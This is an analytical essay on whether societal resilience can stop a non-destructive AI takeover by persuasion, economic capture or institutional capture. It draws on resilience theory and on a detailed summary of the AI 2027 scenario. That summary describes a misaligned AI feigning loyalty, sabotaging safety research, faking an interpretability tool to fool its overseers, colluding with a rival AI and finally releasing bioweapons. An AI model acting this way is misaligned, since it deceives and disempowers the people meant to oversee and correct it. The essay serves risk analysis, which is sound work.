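# Does societal resilience protect against an AI takeover by persuasion and economic capture?

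## What is harm tolerance, and what is a takeover without destruction?

In discussions of risk from artificial intelligence (AI), societal resilience is a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI systems. Developers try to build systems that behave as intended, and governments try to restrict dangerous ones. Resilience is needed when those efforts fail. Proposals include vaccine stockpiles, backup power, hardened computer networks and emergency plans. RAND, an American policy research organisation, compares resilience to civil defence and to the preparations against terrorism that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001.

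One objection to relying on this strategy concerns the most extreme danger in the field, that AI systems take control of society away from people. Preparing for disaster limits the damage an attacker does, but an AI system might gain control while doing little damage, by persuading people, acquiring resources that others depend on, or taking over decisions in governments and companies. A society could therefore be well prepared for catastrophe and still lose control. Writers on the subject use several of the terms in this objection differently, so this section defines them first.

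### Resilience and harm tolerance

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with contributions from over 100 experts, defines resilience as a society's capacity to "resist, absorb, recover from, and adapt to shocks and harms". It sorts protective measures by these four functions. Resistance measures are taken before a shock to make it less likely or less severe. Absorption keeps critical functions going during the shock, recovery restores normal service afterwards, and adaptation changes the system to make it less vulnerable next time. A single measure can do more than one of these.

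Bengio and colleagues give examples of resilience measures for several kinds of harm. To guard against biological attacks, firms that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous genetic sequences. Organisations can prepare incident response protocols for cyberattacks, and schools can teach media literacy so that fewer people fall for AI-generated content. Human-in-the-loop rules, which require a person to approve a system's action before it takes effect, are meant for failures of reliability and control. Bengio and colleagues add that there is little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against AI risks.

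Harm tolerance is the part of resilience that keeps damage survivable when an attack succeeds. A stockpile of antibiotics counts as harm tolerance, but screening DNA orders does not, because screening is meant to stop the attack. In the four-way scheme, harm tolerance is mostly absorption and recovery. Physical resilience is harm tolerance in material systems: health, food, power, communications and supply. Gruetzemacher (2026) names food supply, pharmaceutical supply chains and redundant power infrastructure as priorities in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a framework for emergencies in which AI systems escape human control.

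The objection that resilience cannot stop a takeover is about harm tolerance, especially physical resilience such as backup generators. It may be right about those but wrong about media literacy and human approval rules, which directly affect persuasion and who makes decisions.

### Where a defence acts

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offer a way to locate each measure. They borrow a distinction from climate policy, where mitigation cuts emissions and adaptation prepares society for the warming that comes anyway. The AI counterpart of mitigation is to control which capabilities developers create and who can use them. Bernardi and colleagues expect this to get harder as costs fall. Training GPT-3, a language model from the company OpenAI, took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020 by one estimate; two years later another company, Mosaic,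 claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Users can also strip safeguards from some models cheaply, and thieves can steal models outright. Hence their case for adaptation, which takes the spread of a capability as given and reduces the harm that follows. (They recommend defensive uses of AI as well, citing Vitalik Buterin's case for defensive technology.)

They use "resilience" slightly differently from the 2026 definition, to mean society's capacity to keep adapting by identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring the results.

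Their framework traces harm through a causal chain of five steps. A developer creates a capability (development), and it becomes available to users (diffusion). Someone uses it, or the system operates without a user, in a way that could cause harm (use). A first harmful event results (initial harm), and wider consequences follow (impact). Suppose a criminal uses a language model to write spear-phishing messages (fraudulent emails tailored to their recipients) and sends them to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs when the criminal gets into confidential files about a weapon. The impact occurs if the criminal sells the files to a state that copies the weapon or learns to exploit its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

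Adaptation can act at three points on this chain. Avoidance comes before use and makes the harmful act harder or less worthwhile. For example, the manufacturer might hide its employees' contact details, or the state might threaten punishment. Defence comes between use and initial harm, and includes staff training and tight limits on who can open sensitive files. Remedy, which covers most of harm tolerance, comes between initial harm and impact. The manufacturer might have planted misleading documents among the real ones, making the stolen set less valuable.

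A specified causal path of this sort is a threat model. Bernardi and colleagues work through three, without claiming that any is likely.

| Threat | Initial harm | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election manipulation with AI-generated media | Voters hold false beliefs about the election | Criminal penalties; checks that accounts belong to humans | Awareness campaigns; tools that detect AI content or trace its origin | Transparent investigations; in extreme cases a new election |
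| AI-aided cyberattack on critical infrastructure | Infrastructure goes offline or suffers damage; data theft | International justice agreements; better detection of intrusions | AI-enhanced cyber defence; information sharing | Compensation; redundant infrastructure; rapid repair |
| Loss of control to AI decision-makers | AI systems take high-stakes decisions without effective human oversight | Limits on automation in high-stakes fields | Human approval requirements; audits; whistleblower protection | Removing harmful AI decision-makers from power; shared incident reports |

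Of the remedies in the last column, redundant infrastructure helps regardless of who attacked, but removing an AI system from power requires an authority that is still able to do it.

Much of the case for resilience concerns human attackers, whereas in the takeover argument the attacker is the AI system itself. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, for example, recommends resilience against misuse, and notes that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process organisations follow to adopt new technology.

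### Misalignment and loss of control

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Developers may specify a goal that only approximates what they want, or the system may generalize incorrectly from its training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

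The 2026 report defines loss of control as a situation in which at least one general-purpose AI system has come to "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". According to Bengio and colleagues, the system would need the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to do so, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some consider extinction a plausible outcome, while others think that systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch them first.

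This definition is demanding. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that people routinely lose partial control of complex systems, and aims for arrangements that absorb such losses without catastrophe. Gruetzemacher keeps the narrower sense and divides it into "extremely costly" cases, which require an emergency plan, and "impossible" ones, which require investment beforehand to make recovery possible. He adds that the impossible cases need not end in extinction, but may leave humanity marginalised or stuck in some other bad future indefinitely.

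Humans can also lose control without any AI system planning it. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, which comes from relying too heavily on AI for important decisions. Gruetzemacher similarly distinguishes adversarial from accidental cases, and classes gradual disempowerment as accidental. In gradual disempowerment, humans slowly lose influence as AI replaces their labour and judgement.

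Joe Carlsmith's test for a deliberate takeover, in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, is whether the system chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead to takeover. He allows that the system may at first seek only somewhat more freedom or resources, but expects it to aim directly at takeover at some point. Whether a takeover is deliberate matters in practice because an adversary adapts to countermeasures, as Gruetzemacher points out, whereas an accidental process does not adapt and stops once someone breaks the links that drive it.

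*Takeover Not Required*, an essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as its author's own view, predicts that people will connect increasingly capable AI systems to the economy and to infrastructure because doing so is profitable. It predicts that "Humans will hand over the keys, willingly and enthusiastically", and that a system with goals incompatible with human ones would then be able to divert those resources to its own ends.

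### Takeover and its means

A takeover occurs when an AI system, or several acting together, gains control over society's main decisions and humans cannot reverse it. A model that copies itself to a rented server and hides there may be out of control, but it has not taken over. A takeover also differs from a human coup, in which a small group of people controls the AI and seizes power through it. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes this closely analogous danger.

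Definitions of takeover differ on whether to include power that AIs gain lawfully. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, counts only cases in which misaligned AIs seize effectively all power as takeovers. It excludes power they gain by trading with humans and mostly keeping their agreements. The broader definition above includes lawful accumulation of power if it becomes irreversible. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay considers a peaceful takeover, in which AIs lawfully outcompete humans and accumulate almost all the wealth, much better than a violent one and not very bad in itself.

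The route to power can be destructive, coercive or non-destructive.

A destructive takeover works by killing people or disabling the systems they depend on. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* sketches a "blitz" that includes mass cyberattacks on power, finance and communications. *Extinction Attacks* says an AI with grandiose and alien goals would have reason to attack because humans would resist it. The AI could be secure even if a small part of the population survived.

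A coercive takeover works by threatening destruction, with or without a demonstration. For example, an AI system might black out a large city for an hour and then demand that governments leave its data centres alone.

A non-destructive takeover leaves services running. It can proceed through persuasion, which TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* treats as a separate scenario. It can also proceed through economic capture, which means gaining power by earning, controlling or managing resources on which others depend, or through institutional capture, in which a system gains effective control over an organisation's decisions while the formal structure stays in place. For example, a misaligned system could invest money for thousands of firms, become the adviser their boards always follow, and steer their political donations to candidates who oppose limits on AI, all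 without interrupting services. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* similarly distinguishes between rapid destruction and a gradual accrual of power and resources as ways superhuman AI might come to control the future.

A non-destructive takeover can still end in mass death, because these labels describe only how an AI takes power. The Redwood author, in what he calls low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, thinks the takeover itself could kill a majority of people or almost nobody, and that sparing people might help an AI keep human allies for a while. He separately gives a chance of about 25% that industrial expansion by AIs already in power kills a high fraction of people.

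### The argument

The case against relying on harm tolerance has four premises.

1. Harm tolerance works by limiting and repairing visible damage. Backup systems, medical stockpiles and repair crews respond to an outage, an outbreak or a shortage.
2. Power over a society can change hands without such damage, through persuasion, economic capture or institutional capture.
3. A capable misaligned AI could use those routes. Among the capabilities that Bengio and colleagues consider relevant to loss of control are persuasion, deception, long-term planning and "theory of mind", the ability to infer what people believe and want.
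4. Such an AI would prefer those routes if destruction were made harder. This shift from an obstructed method to another is displacement.

Carlsmith discusses the worry that an AI firmly inhibited against killing or lying would find a takeover plan that technically respects the inhibition, though he notes that this is less clear if the AI has few paths open to it. The fourth premise applies the same reasoning to obstacles in the outside world. Some defenders want AIs to change methods in response to such obstacles. Gruetzemacher describes a security framework by Vermeer and Heitzenrater of RAND that would push superintelligent systems towards methods with a significant chance of failure or detection, and he gives human persuasion as an example.

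The conclusion is that harm tolerance leaves a large part of the takeover risk in place. Harm tolerance could still work well against destructive attacks, and none of the premises is about coercion. The size of the remaining risk depends on how much of the risk was non-destructive to begin with and on the amount of displacement. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the chance of a destructive takeover is 6%, the chance of a non-destructive one is 4%, and harm tolerance halves the 6%. The total falls from 10% to 7%. If an AI thwarted by harm tolerance then succeeds by another route two times out of three, 2 of the 3 percentage points come back and the total is 9%.

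## Why would tolerance of damage fail against a takeover that damages nothing?

The argument against relying on harm tolerance rests on the premises that tolerance works by limiting and repairing visible damage, and that power over a society can change hands without such damage. Engineering has a precise measure of resilience that makes both premises easier to test.

### Resilience as lost service

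Earthquake engineers measure resilience by the service a system loses during a disruption. They write Q(t) for the system's performance at time t, on a scale from 0 (nothing works) to 100 (normal service). For a power grid, Q could be the percentage of normal demand that the grid meets. If a shock arrives at time t₀ and service is back to normal at t₁, the resilience loss is:

loss = ∫ [100 − Q(t)] dt, integrated from t₀ to t₁

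On a graph, the loss is the area between normal service and actual service. It is measured in point-days, and one point-day is one percentage point of service missing for one day. A smaller loss means a more resilient system.

Suppose a cyberattack cuts a grid to 40% of normal supply and engineers restore it at a steady rate over 10 days. The shortfall starts at 60 percentage points and shrinks to zero, so its graph over time is a triangle. The total loss is the triangle's area, ½ × 60 × 10 = 300 point-days. If the operator had hardened the grid beforehand, so that the same attack cut supply only to 70% and repairs took 4 days, the loss would have been ½ × 30 × 4 = 60 point-days, a fifth as much. Limiting the drop alone would have reduced the loss to 150 point-days, and faster repairs alone would have reduced it to 120. Engineers call the ability to limit the drop robustness and the speed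 of recovery rapidity.

An AI system that gained control of the grid operator and kept the electricity flowing would leave Q at 100. The measured loss would be zero whether or not the grid had been hardened, because there would be no shortfall to reduce. If outages became rarer after the AI system took charge, the grid would even count as more resilient than before. Bernardi and colleagues point out that AI decision-makers can seem better than humans on average and still sometimes make much worse decisions.

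The zero depends on what Q measures, however, and Q need not measure electricity. It could instead be the share of the operator's major decisions that humans can still reverse. If that share fell steadily from 100% to 20% over 1,000 days, the loss would be ½ × 80 × 1,000 = 40,000 point-days, and it would grow by 80 more each day after that. Without a recovery there is no t₁, so the total has no upper limit, which is a reasonable way to describe an irreversible takeover.

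Such a Q is difficult to measure. Utilities meter electricity continuously, but no instrument measures whether a board could still overrule the system that advises it, and the board might find out only by trying.

The second premise therefore holds logically, because control and service are different quantities and one can change without the other. How often that would happen in practice depends on how well an AI system could persuade people, gather resources and take over institutions, which cannot be determined from the formula.

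### What harm tolerance takes for granted

Plans to absorb a shock and recover from it depend on four conditions:

- someone notices the harm;
- the harm is bounded, so that reserves can outlast it;
- the responder, meaning the people and institutions that must organise the response, is still free to act;
- there is an earlier state to return to.

A blackout normally meets all four, but capture could break them. Suppose a grid operator adopts a misaligned AI system to forecast demand. Over several years, managers let it buy fuel and schedule repairs too. Eventually it drafts the advice the board uses to make decisions, and the board no longer rejects that advice.

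When a company's board loses the ability to judge its AI system's advice, nothing happens that people would notice at once, as customers notice a blackout. People at the company know that they use the system more than they used to, but this looks like ordinary automation. Bernardi and colleagues observe that harm from AI is hard to detect even when no adversary is hiding it, because AI often contributes to it indirectly and in scattered ways. They contrast this with smoking and climate change, where the causes are simpler and better understood.

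Automation can also remove the people who would have noticed a takeover. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* that differences of background and personality among human employees create friction, which helps the group find problems and change course. A set of AI agents doing the same work may lack that friction. Still, capture would leave traces in contracts, access logs and payments, and a misaligned system could make mistakes, so detecting a takeover would be possible, though harder than detecting a blackout.

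Bounds matter because reserves are finite. A hospital stores enough diesel for a certain number of days, assuming the grid will be back by then. Control by an AI system has no such natural end, since the system can use the money and access it gains in one year to gain more in the next. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some AI risks may be path-dependent, so that a harmful process left unchecked even for a while could do permanent damage. Their example is a labour market disruption that leads to mass discontent and instability, which would be harder to deal with than the early stages of automation. Competitors, regulators and its own budget do limit a captured grid operator, as long as the institutions around it are sound.

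Those institutions would also have to carry out the response. In a blackout, the repair crews and the emergency ministry may be short of power themselves, but they still work to restore it. In a capture, the attacker may control the organisation that ought to respond. If the AI system writes the operator's incident reports, it controls what the regulator learns from them. If the regulator uses a related system to read those reports, it is less independent than it looks. However, a modern state has many possible responders, including courts, legislatures, rival agencies and foreign governments. An AI system would have to capture or neutralise enough of them to prevent an effective response, which is a much larger task than capturing one board.

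After a blackout, engineers know which state they want to restore, and cities can rehearse the restart. But the grid operator's formal structure never changed, so there is no broken part to replace. Its staff can no longer do the work, because the people who used to schedule repairs have retired and nobody trained successors. Recovery would mean rebuilding that knowledge while the AI system was still running the grid. A society able to survive a deliberate shutdown of its AI systems would be better placed to recover. Political systems have some ways to recover that need no physical repair. Authorities have rerun elections in Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia, and Bernardi and colleagues suggest the same remedy where there is strong evidence of AI-driven manipulation. A rerun works if someone independent can order it and voters can reach a different judgement.

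Destructive attacks can also break some of these conditions. An engineered pathogen might spread for weeks before doctors recognised it, and no recovery plan could reverse the deaths. Capture is different because the failures reinforce one another. Late detection gives the AI system time to grow, and as it grows it gains influence over the responder. The delay also leaves less of the earlier state to restore.

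### A bad state can be resilient too

Resilience can mean restoring service quickly, but ecologists also use the word in another sense, which shows why a captured society might be hard to free. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, separated two properties that his colleagues had tended to merge. He called a system stable if it returns quickly to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and resilient if it can absorb change and persist. The engineers' integral, on which small drops and fast returns score well, is closer to what he called stability.

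Holling's account of fishing in the Great Lakes shows how a measure of output can mislead. Before 1930, fishing fleets heavily exploited the lake sturgeon, the herring of Lake Erie and the whitefish of Lake Huron. In each case, catches stayed large for a long time before a sudden collapse. Anyone judging the fishery by its catch would have recorded no loss until the end. When fishing eased, none of the populations showed signs of returning to its earlier size. Holling also thought it conceivable that managing a fish population for the largest sustained catch would raise its chance of extinction. An institution that judges itself only by its output runs a similar risk with AI, because it has a reason to delegate more and more decisions to whatever raises that output.

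*Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems* (Walker, Holling and colleagues, 2004) developed these ideas by picturing a landscape with several basins. A basin is a range of conditions within which a system tends to stay, as a ball tends to stay in a bowl. Many lakes have one basin where the water is clear and another where it is murky and full of algae. As fertiliser and manure from nearby farms slowly add phosphorus to the soil, the clear basin shrinks and the murky one widens. A system can therefore end up in a new basin without moving, because the landscape has changed around it.

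This closely parallels capture while services run. At the imaginary grid operator, each day's work is much like the last, but retirements, long contracts and software that only the AI system can maintain make it harder to return to human management. At some point an attempt to return would fail, even though no visible event marked the change. A backup generator doesn't slow this process, because the power never goes out.

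The new basin may also be very stable. Walker and colleagues state that "resilience is not always a good thing" and that societies can become trapped in undesirable basins. To escape, they need to reduce the basin's resilience. Holling gives crop pests as an example of something unwanted that persists. Humans have easily driven fish stocks to extinction but have found it extremely difficult to eliminate insect pests, whose numbers vary greatly from place to place and which spread back into cleared areas.

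The same reasoning applies to hardened infrastructure. Redundant power, spare communication links and rapid repair would keep an AI system's data centres running as well as hospitals. If people tried to dislodge the system through strikes or sabotage, those protections would absorb the disruption. Harm tolerance protects whatever arrangement is in place, so its value depends on who is in control when the shock comes. It could therefore help entrench a takeover that had already succeeded, rather than merely fail to prevent one. This is an inference from the theory, and no study of AI systems supports or refutes it. The effect would be small if the AI system could build its own protections.

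Escaping a bad basin sometimes requires what Walker and colleagues call transformability, the capacity to create a fundamentally new system when the existing one has become untenable. In south-eastern Zimbabwe, decades of cattle ranching had degraded the land for livestock, and the terms of trade had worsened. A severe drought in the early 1980s then prompted ranchers to combine their ranches into a few wildlife reserves for tourism and hunting. A later abstract on the same theory in *Community Resilience to Climate Change* describes crises as windows of opportunity for such changes. A takeover that kept services running would bring no crisis like the drought, so less would prompt people to organise a change.

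The ecological comparison has limits. Walker and colleagues call their landscape a metaphor and accept that it does not suit every system. Unlike a lake, a misaligned AI might work to deepen the basin it was in. The theory shows that a lasting change of control without visible damage is a coherent possibility, but it does not estimate how likely that is.

Defenders of resilience can draw on the definition by Walker and colleagues, under which a resilient system keeps essentially the same function, structure, identity and feedbacks. A captured government might keep its function and structure, but it would lose the feedback through which voters and courts correct its decisions. By this definition, capture is a failure of resilience, and measures that protect the feedback are resilience measures.

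### Social measures and who carries them out

Defenders can therefore reply that resilience never meant only generators and stockpiles. They are right about the word's meaning, since Bengio and colleagues count media literacy and human approval rules among their examples of resilience. The loss-of-control example from Bernardi and colleagues, in which control passes to AI systems without any breakdown of services, helps show how much such measures add.

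Nobody in the example has to intend harm. AI systems seem more efficient than the people they replace, and ordinary cost-benefit comparisons lead institutions to rely on them. They might replace company directors, government policymakers and military commanders. As the systems' work and audit trails become harder for people to follow, organisations begin to rely on AI auditors too. The initial harm occurs when people can no longer effectively oversee high-stakes decisions on a large scale. Bad decisions may follow, and people may lose the skills to take over again. If the systems are misaligned, the result could be an existential catastrophe.

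Most of the proposed measures, such as limits on automation, human approval, audits and whistleblower protection, act before that point. Regulators could keep AI systems out of certain high-stakes roles until the systems prove trustworthy, much as drugs must pass trials. A 2023 US Senate bill proposed human oversight of nuclear weapons launches. Specialists could attack the audits to find their weaknesses, and researchers could work on getting AI systems to follow human wishes even where humans cannot supervise them.

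These measures address capture more directly than any physical measure, but none is a form of harm tolerance. They are meant to stop control from passing to the AI systems, and most stop working once it has passed. For example, a rule that requires human approval does little if the human approves whatever the system recommends.

Only two measures act after the initial harm. Shared incident reports would let institutions connect scattered failures, which would help people notice a problem but wouldn't undo it. For the second measure, Bernardi and colleagues suggest that government agencies could remove, or "bust", harmful AI decision-makers in critical roles such as corporate management, the way antitrust agencies act against corporate decisions that harm consumers.

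The antitrust comparison weakens the first premise. Antitrust agencies act against firms that are still selling goods, before any shortage, so a remedy can respond to a concentration of power as well as to a breakdown. But the remedy needs investigators who understand the evidence, courts willing to rule against the AI system's owners or users, and officials who enforce the ruling. An agency that relies on AI auditors may lack such investigators, and its officials may not act if the AI system advises or funds the politicians who control the agency. The remedy also needs competent humans to take over the vacant roles, and in the example such people may become scarce.

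Bernardi and colleagues present these measures to illustrate their framework, without vouching for their merits. The example is also easier than deliberate takeover because nobody in it opposes the countermeasures, whereas a misaligned AI could lobby against regulation, mislead auditors or discredit whistleblowers. Countermeasures can also be slow. Society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and the main opponents then were human companies rather than an AI.

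They define resilience as society's capacity to keep adapting. Legislatures, agencies, companies and researchers all take part in adapting, and a non-destructive takeover gains control of some of them. Unlike backup power, the capacity to adapt cannot survive capture, because it consists of institutions' ability to recognise a problem and act on it. Social resilience is thus the most relevant protection against capture, but it has to work early, before capture destroys it.

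### Would existing indicators register capture?

If early action is essential, governments need a way to detect a loss of control. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes three groups of indicators for measuring how resilient a country or another social unit is to AI. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm, such as poor public health. Coping capacity covers resources for the immediate response to a shock, such as medical stockpiles. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term policies that reduce the risk, such as security standards for critical infrastructure.

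Gandhi and colleagues developed indicators for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks, and tried them on Australia with public data. On an existing international index, Australia scored 100% for real-time disease surveillance and reporting, but 61.1% for its health supply chain, which includes stockpiles. Only 15% of its government entities met the required cybersecurity practices in 2024. Gandhi and colleagues could not say whether Australia was resilient enough, because they had no baseline for comparison. A government can still use findings like these to decide where to spend money against a pandemic or a cyberattack.

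Suppose instead that a misaligned AI had gained control over the decisions of the Australian treasury while public services ran normally. The number of hospital beds and the size of the stockpiles would stay the same, and software updates might arrive faster. The indicators closest to measuring such a capture are those that apply to all risks, which cover economic development, state capacity, democracy and peace. State capacity includes tax revenue as a share of the economy and control of territory, neither of which would have to change. It also includes the impartiality of the public service. Ratings for impartiality or democracy could fall, but only if the people who compile them noticed the capture.

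The assessment by Gandhi and colleagues can use questionnaires filled in by local officials, and officials who depended on the AI system for their information would be poor judges of that dependence. The assessment also covers a single moment, so it would miss gradual change unless someone repeated it. Gandhi and colleagues suggest adding data over time in future versions. Government use of AI tools for cybersecurity counts as a strength in the assessment, which makes sense against hackers. But if the tool itself were misaligned, its use would be a weakness, because it would have access to government networks.

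People usually discover how much they rely on a service when it stops, as two episodes from the Australian case show. In 2021 Facebook blocked Australian news for eight days, which disrupted public health messages during the COVID-19 pandemic. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines, police and media, at a cost of more than 1 billion Australian dollars. Dependence on a provider that never stopped would be easier to overlook.

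Gandhi and colleagues deliberately left capture out of their framework. They considered a category for loss of control but judged the necessary definitions "underdeveloped". They hope to add it as research on human oversight progresses, and they name chronic over-reliance on AI and the loss of human skills as other possible extensions. Those two extensions would come closer to measuring whether a society could still regain control.

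Simons and colleagues have since adapted the framework to companies that deploy AI agents, systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. Several of their 16 indicators correspond to the four conditions for harm tolerance. Records of what agents do help people notice harm, and limits on the agents' authority help contain it. Controls that halt an agent and rules that send risky decisions to a human keep people able to respond. Procedures for reversing errors make recovery possible. Simons and colleagues also count the reach of a company's agents as a source of vulnerability, and that reach would grow during an economic capture.

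Simons and colleagues tested the indicators on 21 public documents from Microsoft. Coverage was good where resilience matched the company's product strategy, as in defensive security products. It was weaker on firm limits set in advance, obligations to shut agents down in an emergency, remedies for people harmed by agents, and public disclosure of incidents. They attribute these gaps to conflicts with commercial interests. However, Microsoft may have practices that its public documents don't mention, and one company cannot represent the industry. No one has yet tested whether companies that score well have fewer incidents.

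These indicators could also miss a takeover, because they mainly concern agents that fail or make errors, and a misaligned AI might gain influence by performing well. The controls belong to the company, so they help only while its managers are able and willing to use them.

### Scoring the threats

The table roughly compares threat models using the four conditions. "Yes" means a condition would normally hold, "partly" means it would hold in some cases or for some time, and "no" means the attack would tend to remove it. The scores for the pandemic and the infrastructure attack are based on established preparations, such as disease surveillance and grid repair drills. The score for institutional capture is based mainly on the loss-of-control example. The other three rows are judgements based on the definitions and are the most likely to change, particularly as researchers test how persuasive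 AI systems are.

| Threat | Someone notices | Harm is bounded | Responder is free | Earlier state remains available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Yes, though perhaps late | Partly: depends on countermeasures | Yes, unless illness disables it | Partly: services recover, the dead do not |
| Infrastructure attack | Yes | Yes, if repairs outpace new attacks | Yes | Yes |
| Coercion | Partly: leaders know, the public may not | No: the attacker can repeat the threat | Partly: leaders can refuse at a price | Partly: leaders can withdraw concessions once the threat ends |
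| Persuasion of leaders | No: leaders think the decisions are their own | Partly: terms of office end and rivals object | No: the leaders are the responder | Partly: successors can reverse decisions |
| Economic capture | Partly: wealth and market share are visible, aims are not | No: resources bring more resources | Partly: dependence makes action costly | Partly: skills and alternatives disappear over time |
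| Institutional capture | No: the formal structure looks the same | Partly: other institutions may resist | No for the captured body, partly for others | Partly: legal powers remain, the ability to use them may not |

Harm tolerance works best against the infrastructure attack, and well enough against the pandemic to save many lives. It works worst against persuasion of leaders and institutional capture, because the people who would have to start a recovery may see nothing to recover from. Coercion falls in between, and is the only case outside the first two rows where physical preparations directly affect the outcome. A government whose cities could get through a long blackout would have less to lose by refusing an AI system's demands.

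## At which steps of a detailed takeover scenario would resilience have mattered?

The table above treats each threat as a separate attack, but a misaligned AI could also combine them, for example by winning over officials first and attacking the population later. The value of physical preparations would then depend on when the attack came. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes one such sequence almost month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and his group, the AI Futures Project, is a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. The group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people, and wrote two endings. Humans keep control in the "slowdown" ending, but everyone dies in the "race" ending, which the group wrote first and based on what seemed most plausible to them.

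### The race ending

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose Chinese rival is two months behind. By September 2027, OpenBrain's best system, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies of it and relies on it for cybersecurity. OpenBrain trained Agent-4 to succeed at tasks but could check its honesty only in narrow areas, so it has ended up with goals the company did not intend. It does not try to escape. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in their notes that people would probably notice an escape eventually, so escaping would do Agent-4 more harm than good. An AI that seems loyal gets more responsibility, including the job of designing its successor.

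OpenBrain's safety researchers find warning signs. For example, adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some safety research, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a joint oversight committee with the company. The evidence is circumstantial and China is close behind, so the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

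Agent-4 then builds Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 gives the committee reassuring evidence, including a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts that is accurate in every test but wrongly reports Agent-5's thoughts as harmless. In November the committee lets Agent-5 develop products, lobby the government and work with the military. By December cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress are consulting it for hours a day. It slants its advice and trades favours, but mostly follows the rules. *AI 2027* describes this as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future.

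In 2028 OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public. Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, and they agree to take humans out of the loop. The leading Chinese AI, which has secretly agreed to cooperate with Agent-5, makes the same argument in Beijing. Both countries create special economic zones where AI plans the factories and governments waive regulations, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two governments agree to stop the arms race and replace both AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which they believe will serve both nations. The two AIs design Consensus-1, and it serves them instead.

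By then most diseases have cures, and people who no longer work receive a luxurious basic income. In early 2030 the robot economy outgrows its zones, and captured governments let it expand into areas where people live. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 decides that people are too much of an obstacle. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities and lets them spread silently to almost everyone. It then triggers them with a chemical spray, and drones kill the few survivors.

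The next table marks where physical resilience would have changed this story. The judgements in the last column are inferences from the plot.

| Date | Step | Would physical resilience have changed it? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | The committee keeps Agent-4 in use despite the warnings | No |
| November 2027 | Agent-5 wins the committee's trust and more autonomy | No |
| December 2027 | Senior officials come to rely on Agent-5's advice | No, though it would make an early coup riskier |
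| 2028 | AI enters the military and runs the new industrial zones | Hardly: a less fearful military might have moved more slowly |
| 2029 | Both governments accept Consensus-1 | No |
| Early 2030 | The robot economy expands into human areas | No: governments give permission |
| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 releases biological weapons | Yes: many more people might survive |

At the first step, two committee members could have changed the outcome by switching their votes. Better backup power or larger vaccine stockpiles would not have affected their decision. The government had also prepared for an emergency by agreeing with OpenBrain, in August 2027, on a system to shut down data centres that showed suspicious activity. In the race ending, nobody used it against Agent-5 because the people with the authority to do so trusted Agent-5.

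That trust also grows because no damage has occurred. Earlier warnings of AI-enabled bioweapons and stock market crashes have not come true, so the public dismisses people who warn that Agent-5 is gathering power. By 2029, each week without an AI betrayal makes people more confident. A measure of lost service would read zero in this situation, even while control passed to the AI.

In the December 2027 row, Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup, but humans could probably still shut it down, so it works through existing institutions instead. Kokotajlo and colleagues add in their notes that humans still lead in physical capabilities and have nuclear weapons, and that Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed. Human strength therefore affects the plot by making Agent-5 choose capture over force. Harm tolerance would have strengthened a preference that Agent-5 already had. This is displacement,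 but it rests on Kokotajlo and colleagues' assumption about how a clever AI would behave, not on an observation.

### Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticised the ending in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He left aside whether superhuman AI would arrive so soon or be dangerous by default, and argued that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays about the same. Yet the scenario also expects cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029, and he thinks people in a world that advanced would have much better protection against disease too.

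Buterin would start with three kinds of defence. Filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light would clean indoor air. With passive tests, people would learn within hours that they were infected, and genetic sequencing would detect unknown viruses in the environment. New treatments would strengthen the immune system against a wide range of infections.

He estimates their combined effect with some simple arithmetic. Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by its basic reproduction number, R₀, which is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If countermeasures push the actual number, R, below 1, the outbreak shrinks. Buterin suggests that better air could reduce transmission by a factor of 4, immediate quarantine by a factor of 3, and a basic boost to respiratory immunity by a factor of 1.5:

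R = R₀ / (4 × 3 × 1.5) = R₀ / 18

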